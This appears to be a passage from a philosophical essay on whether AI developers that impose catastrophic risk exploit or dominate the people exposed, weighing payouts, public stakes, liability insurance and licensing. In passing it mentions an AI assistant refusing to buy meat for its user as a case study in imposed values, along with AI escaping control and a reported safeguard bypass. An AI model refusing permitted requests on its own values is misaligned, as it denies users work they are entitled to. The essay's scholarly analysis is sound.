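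A gap between opinion and policy doesn't by itself prove that the public has no control, since democracies are often slow. American voters can elect a Congress that passes one of the three bills, or they can seek regulation from their states. In December 2025 Trump signed an order meant to pre-empt or penalise state rules that his administration considered burdensome (DWT, 2025). In June 2026 a bipartisan draft bill would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). But by December none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim considers this a remarkable shift, and it is some evidence that political pressure works.

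Rules are much harder to contest when they are secret. In August the White House finished its framework for reviewing new models and planned to share the details only with selected companies, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but clearly defines neither. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out that by October the government still hadn't published the framework, and outsiders didn't know whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A citizen who thinks the review is too weak can't say which part to fix.

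Developers can challenge the government much more easily than the exposed can challenge developers. Courts would quickly block any attempt by the administration to impose compulsory licensing without a statute, according to the legal journal Just Security. Anthropic has gone to court against the Pentagon. But American federal courts generally require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury, so someone whose only complaint is a small chance of dying in a future catastrophe would struggle to get a hearing.

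Europeans have one power that Americans lack, because the AI Act lets the European Commission order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. Withdrawal would hurt the company, which would lose several hundred million rich customers. But the company could still run the same model in Texas, and a catastrophe that started there would reach Europe too.

### Whom a state's check protects

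Even if the US government had complete control over American developers, the farmer might still have no protection, because a government can restrain a company for reasons that have nothing to do with him.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is an example of a government using its power against a developer. According to the Brennan Center, the Department of Defense designated the company a "supply chain risk" in February 2026 after it refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. In August a court in California found that a parallel designation, under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the first designation 2–1, and that ruling still stood in mid-November. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its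 own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The US government's severe punishment of Anthropic counts against the idea that developers answer to nobody. But it punished the company for trying to limit what the military could do with its models, so an American who fears surveillance was arguably safer before the government intervened.

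The June order had little to do with protecting foreigners either. Its stated reason was American national security, and it treated everyone abroad as a possible threat. The woman in Jakarta lost the models' benefits, while Anthropic kept the models and the ability to train better ones. She may have gained a little protection from criminals who would have used the models to break into computers, but nobody in Washington had to consider her interests.

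The order was also arbitrary, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Amazon had apparently reported a way around the models' safeguards, and the government acted without formal tests or agreed thresholds for danger. If officials can shut down a model whenever they like without publishing their reasons, the public depends on their goodwill as well as the developer's. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing it to the other, which hasn't happened so far.

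A government that cares only about its own citizens could still protect everyone from extinction. If the United States stops a system that would have killed all Americans, it also saves Indonesians. The two countries' interests diverge when the American government thinks that winning a race with a rival is worth some risk of catastrophe. An American president might weigh that risk against a gain in American military power, but Indonesians would bear the risk without sharing the gain.

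Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between states to build superintelligence would also be bad for people in the country that won it. They start from the racers' assumption that superintelligence would decide any war. A system strong enough to defeat a superpower would also give the people who controlled it unprecedented power at home, and they would have built it fast and in secret, without public input. The argument depends on that assumption, which may be wrong. But anyone who wants the state to take AI from companies because the companies' power is unchecked should explain what would check the state.

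People in countries without leading developers have few direct ways to check developers' power. Their governments can set conditions on selling AI there, but few markets are as valuable as the EU's. Some countries control things that developers need. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, but Indonesia and Nigeria have nothing comparable.

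The people exposed to risk might do better through international law. Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI, based on the right to life and the precautionary principle. Under that principle, governments should not wait for certainty before preventing serious and irreversible harm. They acknowledge that no international framework yet addresses the risk of extinction, and lawyers disagree about what the principle requires. A court might also reject the argument, or a powerful country might ignore a ruling that accepted it.

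Small countries have sometimes used this route, though. Law students from Pacific islands began a campaign in 2019 that led the UN General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice about climate change. In 2025 the court advised that states have legal duties to protect the climate. The opinion isn't binding and hasn't stopped anyone from burning coal, but lawyers can cite it in cases where the ruling will be binding. A similar request about AI would let the farmer's government raise his complaint, though he might still be unable to stop a training run.

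### Law, customers and rivals

A defender of developers can object that they face the same kinds of checks as ordinary companies. A supermarket is far more powerful than any of its shoppers, but it doesn't dominate them, because inspectors can close it for selling bad meat and customers can leave for a rival across the street. AI companies also have to obey laws, please customers and worry about competitors, so on this view they don't dominate anyone either.

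The comparison works fairly well for a developer's customers. They can switch chatbots, and companies respond to what customers want. Hamilton gives the example of Apple, which lets people ask apps not to track them, and thinks this kind of control makes companies less dominating. A developer that secretly doubled its prices or leaked its users' conversations would lose business quickly.

A supermarket has a reason to keep its meat safe, because the people who would eat bad meat are its shoppers, and they can shop elsewhere. Most of the people exposed to an AI developer's risks aren't its customers. Even its customers have little reason to switch to a safer company. Either company could cause a catastrophe that kills them whichever one they use, so switching hardly changes their chance of dying in one and may leave them with a worse chatbot.

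Rivals help even less, since the pressure they put on one another is developers' usual excuse for not slowing down. That pressure doesn't put a developer under the control of the people it endangers. The developer can therefore still dominate them, though it might argue that competition leaves it no choice and so it can't impose risks at will. In the same way, workers are no freer when a quota keeps their overseer from being lenient.

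That leaves the law, which protects people very unevenly. A Californian can vote for the politicians who write her state's AI law and can read the safety framework that it makes companies publish. She can't stop a model, but a developer has to take some notice of people like her. A German is better protected in one way, because her regulator can order a model off the market. The farmer gains from both laws insofar as they make developers more careful everywhere, but he had no vote on either and would have no say if legislators in Sacramento or Brussels repealed them.

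## Whether a fair division of gains removes the wrong

Suppose the farmer received a fair share of developers' profits every year. He would still have no vote in Sacramento or Brussels, and no way to stop a training run. Someone who thinks developers exploit him anyway can argue as follows:

1. The developer alone sets the terms on which people bear the risk.
2. The people exposed to the risk cannot refuse it.
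3. The developer profits from that position.
4. Anyone who profits from unchecked power over people who cannot refuse exploits them, whatever share of the gains they receive.
5. Therefore, the developer exploits the people exposed to the risk, even if it pays them a fair share.

The argument combines Pettit's view of domination with Vrousalis's view of exploitation, though neither philosopher applies his view to AI. The first two premises fit decisions about training better than decisions about release, and the third holds only if developers' never facing a veto counts as a gain from the people who lack one. Even if all three premises are true, a fairness theorist will still deny that profiting from power is exploitation when the shares are fair.

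### Five versions of the worked case

The developer in the worked case can pay each exposed person 12 and keep most of the gains, or pay 30, which leaves each side with 20. It can also decide alone, or need everyone's permission. That makes four versions. In a fifth, the developer decides alone but pays out the whole 50, so each exposed person nets 40 and the developer keeps nothing. (It is doubtful that billions of people could ever hold individual vetoes. In the versions with a veto, assume that they do and that they all say yes.)

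| Version | Fairness account | Vulnerability account | Domination account | Structural account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 12, decides alone | Exploits | Exploits | Exploits | Exploits |
| Pays 30, decides alone | Doesn't exploit | Depends on its precautions | Exploits | Theorists would differ |
| Pays 12, people have a veto | Exploits, unless consent cancels the wrong | Depends why they accept | Only if it uses their poverty | Depends why they accept |
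| Pays 30, people have a veto | Doesn't exploit | Doesn't exploit | Doesn't exploit | Doesn't exploit |
| Pays 50, decides alone | Doesn't exploit | Doesn't exploit | Dominates without exploiting | Doesn't exploit |

The accounts disagree most clearly about a developer that decides alone and pays 30. A fairness theorist thinks people have received everything they were due. A domination theorist thinks they received it only because the developer chose to pay. Structural theorists would probably disagree with each other. Those who look for a gain from constraining others will find one here, but Young would classify shutting people out of the decision as domination, which she distinguished from exploitation.

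Someone with a veto might accept only 12 because she needs cash this week and can't hold out for more. The developer would then be using its wealth against her poverty, which Vrousalis could condemn. Or she might know the risk and not much mind it. Ferguson would then say that her valid consent cancels the wrong of the unfair division. He points out that on one standard theory, having a right means having the power to demand or waive its enforcement, so a right to fair terms that she couldn't waive wouldn't be a right. An unfair payment can therefore be acceptable if she had a veto and chose not to use it. Paying her well afterwards can't make up for denying her a veto, because being paid for something doesn't amount to consenting to it.

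When the developer pays out all 50, it doesn't exploit anyone on any of the accounts, because it gains nothing. If a fair division has to be equal, the exposed people now receive too much, but the developer chose these terms and so has little ground for complaint. The developer still dominates people, because it still decides alone how much risk to impose next year.

Giving the profits to charity doesn't count as keeping nothing in this sense. Vrousalis considers a kindly capitalist who gives all her profits away. Competition still makes her get as much work out of her employees as she can, so he thinks she treats them at work much as a greedy owner would. A developer that made 20 from each exposed person and spent it on malaria research would likewise have profited from them before deciding where the money went.

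### The kind master

Republican philosophers often discuss a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he wants. The master has never interfered and probably never will, but as Maheshwari and Nyholm explain, republicans object that he has the power to. The slave may have as many options as a free man, but he has them only by permission. Someone who receives 30 from a developer that could have paid 12 is in a similar position regarding the payment and, more importantly, the risk.

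The example shows that the master dominates the slave, but not that he exploits him. Vrousalis imagines a master with two slaves. One produces more than she needs to live on, and the master takes the surplus. The other produces just enough to stay alive, so he gets nothing from her. Vrousalis finds it plausible that the master exploits only the first, although he owns both. A kind master who takes nothing is like the developer that pays out all 50.

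Testing the argument's last premise requires a case in which the master makes a profit and shares it fairly. Suppose he puts the slave to work on his farm and gives him half the gains, which is what a free labourer with good prospects could have bargained for. Many people would still say that he exploits the slave. If no wage would change their minds, that is good evidence that a fair division isn't always enough to prevent exploitation.

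A fairness theorist can reply that half isn't fair in this case. The free labourer gives up only his work, while the slave also gives up the freedom to leave. Perhaps no wage could fairly compensate him for that, in which case the example doesn't contain a fair division. Slavery is also so terrible that we may be ready to apply any word of condemnation to it, including "exploitation". And a developer controls much less of the farmer's life than a master controls of a slave's, since the farmer can marry, move house or change jobs without the developer's permission.

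### A fair price from someone with all the power

Ferguson's example of a rescuer who asks a fair price supports the opposite conclusion, because he has the same power over the woman in the pit as a rescuer who demands a million euros.

Ferguson considers how a defender of Vrousalis might respond. Suppose the rescuer had sealed the pit, fenced it off and posted the price of a rescue, and she climbed the fence, pried off the cover and jumped in. If fairness means that people bear the full cost of their own choices, a million euros is now a fair price, and anyone who still thinks he exploits her must accept that exploitation can be fair. Ferguson replies that two other conclusions are easier to accept. One, suggested by the philosopher Serena Olsaretti's work, is that she is responsible for being in the pit but this doesn't settle how much she should have to pay. The other is to accept the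 harsh view of fairness and conclude that he doesn't exploit her. Whichever is right, the people exposed to AI risk didn't put themselves at risk, so the case does little to show that a developer that pays them fairly still exploits them.

The only surgeon in a remote region is a bigger problem for the argument against developers. Nobody checks what she charges and her patients can't realistically refuse, so the last premise implies that she exploits them even by charging a modest fee. That is very hard to believe, and Vrousalis doesn't believe it either. He thinks exploiters must benefit by *using* their power over someone, which the surgeon may not do.

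The last premise is therefore too strong, but a weaker version might be true. Perhaps someone exploits people if she uses unchecked power over them to gain something she couldn't have gained if they had been able to refuse. The surgeon doesn't meet this condition, because she could still charge her modest fee if another surgeon moved to the region. The rescuer who demands a million euros does meet it, because nobody would pay him that much if someone else were standing nearby with a rope.

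Whether the developer exploits the people it exposes to risk depends on what they would have done with a veto. If they would all have accepted 30, as Nash's bargaining rule predicts, the developer would have made its 20 anyway, and its power only let it avoid asking. It then resembles a man who takes his neighbour's car and leaves the going rental rate, which is outrageous but not obviously exploitative. But if they would have refused, the developer's whole profit depends on their being unable to, even if it pays them 30.

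Somebody would certainly refuse, but as with the airport and its neighbours, a single refusal can't prove exploitation. It seems more reasonable to ask whether the project would have passed some decent collective procedure, such as a vote. The developer gained little by not holding a vote if most people would have approved the project at 30. If most would have rejected it, the developer is profiting from a decision it had no right to make for them. Nobody knows how such a vote would go. Many Americans tell pollsters that they want AI development to slow down, but the pollsters didn't ask what they would want if they received a share of the profits.

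### Gilabert's mixed account

The philosopher Pablo Gilabert, in *Exploitation, Solidarity, and Dignity*, argues that exploitation combines a misuse of power with a bad result. On his account, A exploits B by using greater power to get B to benefit A more than B should. He is mainly interested in workers, and illustrates their situation with four outcomes:

| What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
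| B works on A's terms | 7 | 3 |
| B turns A down, and A leaves her alone | 3 | 2 |
| B turns A down, and A punishes her | 2.5 | 1 |
| They cooperate on better terms for B | 6 | 4 |

B accepts 3 because her alternatives are worse. A could offer her 4 and still do very well, but doesn't. Both get less if the deal falls through, but B is much less able to wait than A is, so A can set the terms.

Gilabert uses solidarity to judge which terms are wrong. He defines it as acting for the sake of other people's freedom and well-being as well as one's own. He thinks human dignity requires solidarity, and he sums up its economic demands with the socialist slogan "from each according to their abilities, to each according to their needs". On his account, A can exploit B however A became so powerful, but the exploitation is worse if A helped to make B vulnerable, as colonial powers and predatory lenders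 have done. By that standard, the fact that AI developers create the danger themselves counts against them.

Gilabert thinks Vrousalis can't identify exploitation without some view about who should get what. He returns to Ant and Grasshopper and adds the option of a decent job, which would leave Ant with 11.5 and Grasshopper with 2.5. He also supposes that giving free shelter would now be a loss to Ant, leaving Ant with 9 and Grasshopper with 3. Gilabert thinks the job might involve domination without wrongful exploitation if Ant worked hard all summer while Grasshopper enjoyed the sun. He also mentions the rulers in Orwell's *1984*, who seem to dominate people for pleasure rather than wealth.

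In the worked case, a developer that could pay 12 but pays 30 has power and declines to misuse it, and Gilabert says explicitly that powerful people can use their position to pursue fair terms. But he counts self-determination as well as money when he compares results, and thinks all members of a society should be able to authorise, contest and change the economic structure they live under. Someone who receives 30 but has no say in that structure has arguably still had a bad result.

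So the mixed account could support either verdict, depending on whether people's lack of a say is part of the result or only part of how the developer reached it. Gilabert also presents his conditions as sufficient for wrongful exploitation but doesn't claim they are necessary, so a developer that doesn't meet them might still be exploiting people in some other way.

### How people use the word

Ordinary speakers seem to combine power and unequal gains much as Gilabert does. The best evidence is a study by Ferguson and colleagues, who wrote 31 scenarios about making and trading mugs. Ferguson (2022) registered the design in *How Do Philosophers Understand Exploitation?* before the survey began. The scenarios varied in whether one side exercised power, whether the gains were unequal, and other features such as bad luck, unmet needs, disrespect and whether the power came from an injustice.

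Each participant first saw the same two control scenarios, followed by eight others drawn at random. Philosophers could choose to see ten more. After each scenario, participants answered the question "Based only on the information provided, how exploitative is this scenario in your opinion?" The researchers found philosophers through blogs, a mailing list and about 2,600 email addresses from leading departments. They recruited members of the public through a website that pays people to take surveys, first mainly in Britain and then in the United States.

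Ferguson and colleagues collected over 23,000 ratings. When both sides gained equally and neither had special power, the vast majority of participants said the sale was not exploitative at all. Ratings of exploitation were especially high when one side's power came from an injustice. Disrespectful attitudes mattered much less, which counts slightly against Vrousalis's 2013 argument, where he used disrespect to connect exploitation with domination. But he could reply that the disrespect lies in using someone's weakness for profit, which a rude seller with no power over anyone doesn't do.

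The finding that unequal gains and monopoly power reinforce each other partly supports benefit-sharing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate an ordinary sale 5 out of 100 for exploitation. Unequal gains add 20 points, monopoly power adds 15, and having both adds another 20. A monopolist who takes most of the gains then scores 60. If he shared them equally, his score would fall to 20, because he would lose both the 20 points for unequal gains and the 20 for the combination. People who judged AI developers this way would think that a fair payment removed most of the exploitation but not all of it.

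Jacobin's *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation* (2026), the researchers' own account of their findings, reports that people on both sides understand exploitation as the unjust use of power to gain at someone else's expense. The researchers say this vindicates the Left's criticism of economic relations, but that goes too far, because people can agree about what exploitation means and still disagree about where it happens. The libertarian Robert Nozick, whom they quote mocking Marx's theory, could have accepted their definition and denied that an employer who pays the market wage uses power unjustly.

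Le Pargneux and Cushman (2024) found that people hold parties with more bargaining power to stricter moral standards. If that extends to companies, the public may expect more from an AI developer than from a hardware store.

This kind of evidence can help settle what the word means. Someone who says that "exploitation" just means an unfair share is using the word differently from most speakers, including most philosophers. But the evidence can't settle whether profiting from power is wrong when the shares are fair. Survey participants judged how exploitative the sales were, not how wrong they were, and many people can make the same moral mistake. A person who dislikes the price of a mug can also refuse to buy it.

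### If what remains is domination

A fairness theorist can agree that a developer that pays 30 still wrongs people, but argue that the wrong is domination. On this view, also calling it exploitation confuses two complaints that need different remedies.

This is a reasonable reply, but fairness theorists have a similar problem. If exploitation is just unfairness, we don't need a separate word for it either. Vrousalis gives the example of a woman fleeing persecution who hides under the sails of a man's boat while he rows across a river. Perhaps she takes unfair advantage of him, but it would be strange to say that she exploits him, since she has no power over him. The example suggests that exploitation involves power, though it doesn't show that exploitation can be fair.

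Having a word for profitable domination is also useful in practice, because profit gives those with power a reason to keep it. A master who gets nothing from his slave might free him on a whim, but one who profits from him will send men to bring him back if he escapes. Similarly, a developer that keeps none of the gains has no financial reason to oppose a law that would give the public a say, but one that makes 20 from each of billions of people has an enormous financial reason to oppose it, even if it pays those people fairly.

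Sharing the gains fairly was supposed to show that the people exposed to risk have no complaint left. If they can still complain of domination, it doesn't show that, even if we accept the fairness theorist's view that only an unfair division of gains counts as "exploitation".

### Counting control as one of the gains

The fairness theorist might instead say that control is one of the goods that people should share. On this view, a developer that pays 30 and decides everything alone hasn't divided the gains fairly, so the case isn't a counterexample to the fairness account. Maheshwari and Nyholm discuss a view of this kind from the philosopher Aaron James. He thinks people have a basic interest in avoiding risks in certain parts of their lives, especially risks outside their control, and that one way to respect this interest is to let them control their own exposure.

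If control is a good like any other, it should have a price. Suppose each exposed person values having a say at 5. Without it, the project costs her 15 instead of 10, and the surplus falls to 35. An equal split would then require paying her 32.50, leaving each side with 17.50. On this view, the developer could answer the complaint about control by paying her an extra 2.50.

That can't be right, because the developer alone has also decided that a say is worth 5. If she thinks it is worth 15, nobody has to listen to her. The developer could ask her what she would accept and respect her answer, but then it would be giving her some control, not just paying her for the lack of it. Maheshwari and Nyholm also discuss the philosopher John Oberdiek's view that someone who wrongly imposes a risk acts as though he had authority over another person's life. If Oberdiek is right, paying that person for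 the loss doesn't give the one who imposed the risk that authority.

The fairness theorist can reasonably avoid this problem by insisting that people exposed to risk receive actual control rather than its cash value. Fairness would then require the same thing of developers as the domination account does. The two theories would still disagree about why sole control is wrong, but a developer couldn't satisfy either with money.

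Redistributing money can sometimes reduce domination, though. Vrousalis discusses a proposal by the political theorist Joseph Carens in which firms try to maximise profits but taxes make everyone's income equal afterwards. Under capitalism, a boss who tells a cook to use mushrooms instead of tomatoes can offer her a raise or threaten to fire her. Under Carens's scheme, she learns from the same instruction only that tomatoes are scarce. Vrousalis thinks the second boss doesn't dominate her. Redistribution works here because the boss's power came from money. A developer's power to expose the farmer to a catastrophe doesn't depend on his poverty, so the developer could still start its next training run even if everyone had the same income.

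### A small wrong beside large benefits

Finally, a defender of developers can grant that some wrong remains but argue that it matters little. If AI cured most cancers and paid everyone 30, it might seem petty to complain that nobody held a vote.

Gilabert answers a similar defence of capitalism, that exploitation is acceptable if it makes everyone richer. He replies that exploiting people is bad even if they end up better off, so we should keep asking whether we could get the same benefits without it. He also doubts that high productivity requires exploitation. Where it does, he thinks people who already have plenty may do better to improve their relationships than to produce more.

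The last of these replies is weak when applied to AI, because a woman with cancer isn't hoping for more possessions, and billions of people don't have plenty. But the first reply is good, because the benefits of AI count in favour of letting developers decide alone only if people couldn't have those benefits otherwise.

In the worked case, suppose an outside check on the developer would cause delays that reduce the yield from 50 to 47. The surplus would fall from 40 to 37, and an equal split would give each side 18.50 instead of 20. The benefit to weigh against the domination is therefore the 1.50 each side gains when the developer decides alone, not the full 20. If the check also reduced the chance of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.7 percent, the expected loss would fall from 10 to 7 and the surplus would return to 40, so people would give up nothing by having a say.

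The defence is much stronger if a check would stop the project altogether. Each exposed person would then lose an expected gain of 20, and some would lose a cure that could have saved their lives. A developer might be right that people were voting against their own interests. But it would be asking them to trust its judgement about a risk to their lives when it stood to make 20 from each of them by going ahead.

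## What kinds of control would answer the complaint

A developer wouldn't need that trust if the people exposed to the risk had some control over it. But there are many kinds of control, and some would do nothing for the farmer. Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, asks which ways of owning AI companies would spread the gains and which would strengthen public oversight. The same question applies to measures other than ownership:

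| Measure | Example | Changes the division? | Changes the power? | Accounts it could satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | Alaska's oil dividend | Yes | Hardly | Fairness |
| Public stakes with votes | Sanders's bill | Yes, for Americans | Yes, for Americans | Fairness and domination, but only for Americans |
| Strict liability and compulsory insurance | Nuclear power | Partly | A little, through insurers | Fairness and vulnerability, in part |
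| Licensing | The MONITOR Act | No | Yes | Vulnerability, and domination if the regulator answers to the exposed |
| Collective veto | Finnish municipalities and nuclear plants | Usually, through bargaining | Yes | Domination, and probably fairness |

A structural theorist would add that any of these measures has to bind every developer, because otherwise the race goes on.

### Payments as a right and as a favour

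Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth fund since 1982. Under a statutory formula, the state takes 21 percent of the fund's net income over the last five years and divides half of that equally among eligible residents. In 2016 the formula called for about $1.36 billion, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed roughly half of it, and each resident got $1,022. A state senator and two former legislators sued, but the Alaska Supreme Court upheld the veto in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). Nobody can spend the fund's principal without amending the state constitution, but the dividend depends on what the legislature appropriates each year and whether the governor vetoes any of it. For 2026 the legislature chose $1,000, and residents also got $200 for energy costs, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

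Alaskans had received payments under a statutory formula for more than thirty years but still had no secure right to them. They could at least vote against the governor, whereas people who receive money from a developer can't vote out its executives. Governor Walker dropped out of the 2018 election, and the winner had promised bigger dividends.

Pettit (2007), in *A Republican Right to a Basic Income?*, argues that if everyone has a right to an income, people who rely on it don't have to claim it as a separate group dependent on others' goodwill. Suppose a developer pays a woman $500 a month and she gives up her night job. A legal right to the money would make her less dependent on employers without making her more dependent on the developer. But if the developer can stop paying whenever it likes, she depends on the developer instead. When her government considers limits on AI training, the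 developer can remark that the payments would be hard to keep up, which gives her a new reason to oppose the limits.

One worry about voluntary stakes is that companies may offer them in return for favorable treatment. Altman says he wants Americans to share in AI's success, but a speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* mentions other theories, including that he wants government contracts or the president's friendship. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may be seeking insurance against regulation. Motives are hard to prove, and a fairness theorist needn't care about them. But if a gift persuaded the government not to regulate, the public would have more money but less control over AI companies.

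Even a secure payment protects people only from some kinds of power. *Non-Domination, Workplace Republicanism, and the Justification of Worker Voice and Control* (Breen 2017) describes two republican answers to domineering bosses. Pettit and others would use a basic income to make quitting easier, while "workplace republicans" want workers to have a say in how bosses run the firm. The farmer can't quit a risk of extinction, so only a say could protect him from it. *Freedom, exit and basic income* distinguishes mitigating domination from reducing or eliminating it. A guaranteed income would at best mitigate the farmer's domination, since he would live more comfortably under the same power.

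### Votes as well as dividends

Sanders wants to give the public "the ability to stand up and say no" (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). His bill would reserve one of the seven seats on its commission for an expert in AI safety and another for someone who represents public safety, according to its summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. No political party could hold more than four seats. With half of a company's votes, the commission could block any motion that needed a majority, but it couldn't pass one alone.

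But shareholders rarely vote on training runs, so the commission would have to work mainly through the company's board. *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (IANS, 2026) reports that the bill would also give the government seats on the board, and that companies or shareholders could challenge the forced transfer of stock as unconstitutional.

*Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026) objects that public ownership would bring strong bureaucratic oversight, which isn't the same as democratic control. A few officials might decide complicated technical questions without much transparency. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms*, reports a partial answer from Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who defend a tax of this kind. They say that a stake created by Congress would be more accountable than the Trump administration's deals with companies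 such as Intel. That seems right about how the government would acquire the shares, but a vote in Congress wouldn't make the commission's later decisions any more transparent.

Ownership would also give the public a financial reason to accept the risk. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that the plan would give the government control over AI companies and an incentive to keep them from ever failing. The bill's ban on bailouts partly addresses this. But the fund couldn't sell its shares, and its dividend would rise and fall with their value. If a pause in training cut that value by a fifth, a dividend of $1,000 would fall to $800. The commissioners would have to promote both public safety and financial solvency. Voters would notice losing $200 much sooner than they would notice a slightly smaller chance of catastrophe.

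Americans would at least be weighing their own money against their own lives. But executives already decide how much risk Indonesians face, and the bill would only add seven American commissioners to those making that decision.

### Making developers pay for accidents

Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, asks what we owe to people who suffer severe harm from activities that benefit society. One answer is strict liability, which makes whoever carries out the activity pay for the harm even if they were careful. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes strict liability for AI developers, modeled on nuclear power liability. Only the developer would be liable, not its suppliers. The law would require the developer to buy insurance and would cap its liability so that insurers could afford to cover it.

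In the worked case, full insurance would cost at least 10 per person. Suppose a precaution costing 5 would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. The premium could then fall to 1, so the developer would save 4 after paying for the precaution. If the precaution cost 15, the developer would rather pay the original premium, even if Goodin's duty to protect people required the precaution.

A cap on liability weakens the developer's incentive to take precautions. If the developer owed at most 200 per person, the premium would be only 2, and even the precaution costing 5 would cost more than it saved. American law limits compensation for a nuclear accident to about $16 billion, which would come to about $2 each if shared among everyone alive.

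Insurers can also take some power from developers by inspecting them, charging the careless more, or refusing cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests requiring insurance only for specific catastrophic risks and only for the few developers at the frontier. It warns that the largest companies would avoid outside scrutiny by insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries, if the law let them. One alternative is a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear operators have. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, and so would have a reason to monitor them.

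The same proposal calls halting AI for lack of insurance a pyrrhic victory. Many people exposed to the risk would disagree. If no insurer will take a risk at any price, it seems odd to make the public take it for nothing. Still, an insurer that refused cover would be protecting its own money. The people exposed to the risk wouldn't choose the insurer, and they couldn't overrule it if it decided the premium was worth the risk.

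### Licensing and the regulator's own power

A licensing regulator could stop a dangerous project before it hurt anyone. The MONITOR Act covers only releases. To prevent disasters during training, the regulator would have to license training too. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how such a power might work if the US government ran a single national project to build AI that matched people at every mental task. Congress would give a board legal authority to approve or reject new training runs, and the project would have to make a positive case for safety before each new stage.

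The board would consist of technical experts. If they were competent and honest, a vulnerability theorist might ask for no further protection. A domination theorist would also want the people exposed to the risk to be able to challenge the experts. Nuclear licensing again offers a precedent. American law lets anyone whose interests a reactor may affect ask for a hearing before the regulator licenses it, and the regulator usually presumes that people within about 50 miles qualify. Everyone on earth would qualify if the risk were extinction. No hearing could accommodate 8 billion people, but foreign governments and public-interest groups could speak for many of them.

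A state that can stop developers may itself dominate people. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should run such a project, but wants it to have contingency plans for an internal power grab. Katzke and Futerman raise much the same danger.

That danger is a strong argument against letting the state run the systems itself, but a weaker one against licensing. A regulator that can only refuse permission can't turn an AI system on the president's opponents. It could still approve a friend's project and block a rival's, so it would need published rules and courts that could overturn its decisions. Keeping licensing separate from ownership would also help, because a government that owned half of a developer would be deciding whether to license its own investment. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defends public ownership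 on democratic grounds and notes that federal agencies already use public stakes to influence corporate decisions.

Hamilton describes republican freedom as a kind of "antipower", meaning that people have power over those who govern their lives. By that standard, replacing an executive with an official helps only if the people whose lives are at stake can hold the official to account.

### Why the public should decide

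Experts know more about AI than most voters do, so a critic might ask why the public should have any say. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) considers this question about the values of AI systems. If an AI assistant refuses to buy meat for its user, for example, should moral experts decide whether assistants behave like this, or should the people affected?

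Some people argue that the public would decide better, because people know what is good for them or because a large group's errors tend to cancel out. Steingrüber and Baum reply that errors cancel out only if voters are reasonably competent and don't all make the same mistakes, and that experts could vote too. They pay more attention to the argument that imposing values on people is wrong whatever the results. They understand this wrong as coercion, since the assistant stops people from buying meat rather than ordering them to give it up. If we knew which values were correct, they could justify the refusal. Since reasonable people disagree, perhaps only a democratic decision can justify it.

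Steingrüber and Baum think a defender of this argument has to establish four claims, and they find difficulties with each. They don't discuss catastrophic risk, but we can ask how each claim would fare there:

| Claim | Difficulty for an AI's values | What changes for risk |
|---|---|---|
| People really are coerced | The user can switch assistants or buy the meat herself | Nobody can go elsewhere |
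| The coercion is unjustified | A rule for acting under moral uncertainty might justify it | Experts can settle more of the dispute, but not all of it |
| A democratic procedure would justify it | The procedure itself needs justifying, and people may agree on too little | A small agreement may be enough, but it is harder to say who should vote |
| Experts couldn't prevent the coercion | They could make sure that people have many different AIs to choose from | More developers may mean more risk |

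Steingrüber and Baum compare a fussy assistant to a supermarket that sells only vegan food, which coerces nobody as long as people can shop elsewhere. The farmer can't avoid the risk by going elsewhere, so on this point the case for democratic control is much stronger for risk than for fussy assistants. However, Steingrüber and Baum define coercive power as the ability to restrict what people are free to do, and a small chance of death doesn't clearly restrict anyone. The farmer would do better to complain of domination in Pettit's sense.

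Much of the disagreement about AI risk is also factual. Experts may be able to estimate how likely a system is to escape control, though so far they have done it badly. But they have no special authority on whether a cure for cancer is worth a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, because that isn't a technical question.

A limit on risk may be easier to agree on than an AI's values. The values have to cover everything from eating meat to wording emails, so a short list of principles that everyone accepts wouldn't be much use. The limit could be a single number, and people who agree on little else might agree that no company should take a 1 percent chance of killing them. The harder problem is that the risk affects everyone alive, and no electorate includes them all.

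Steingrüber and Baum conclude that a combination of expert judgement and public participation may work best, along with safeguards against AI monopolies. For risk, it would be sensible for experts to estimate the danger, the public to decide how much to accept, and a regulator to enforce that limit. Safeguards against monopolies are less suited to risk, since breaking up one careful developer could create several careless ones.

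### Assemblies, holdouts and majorities

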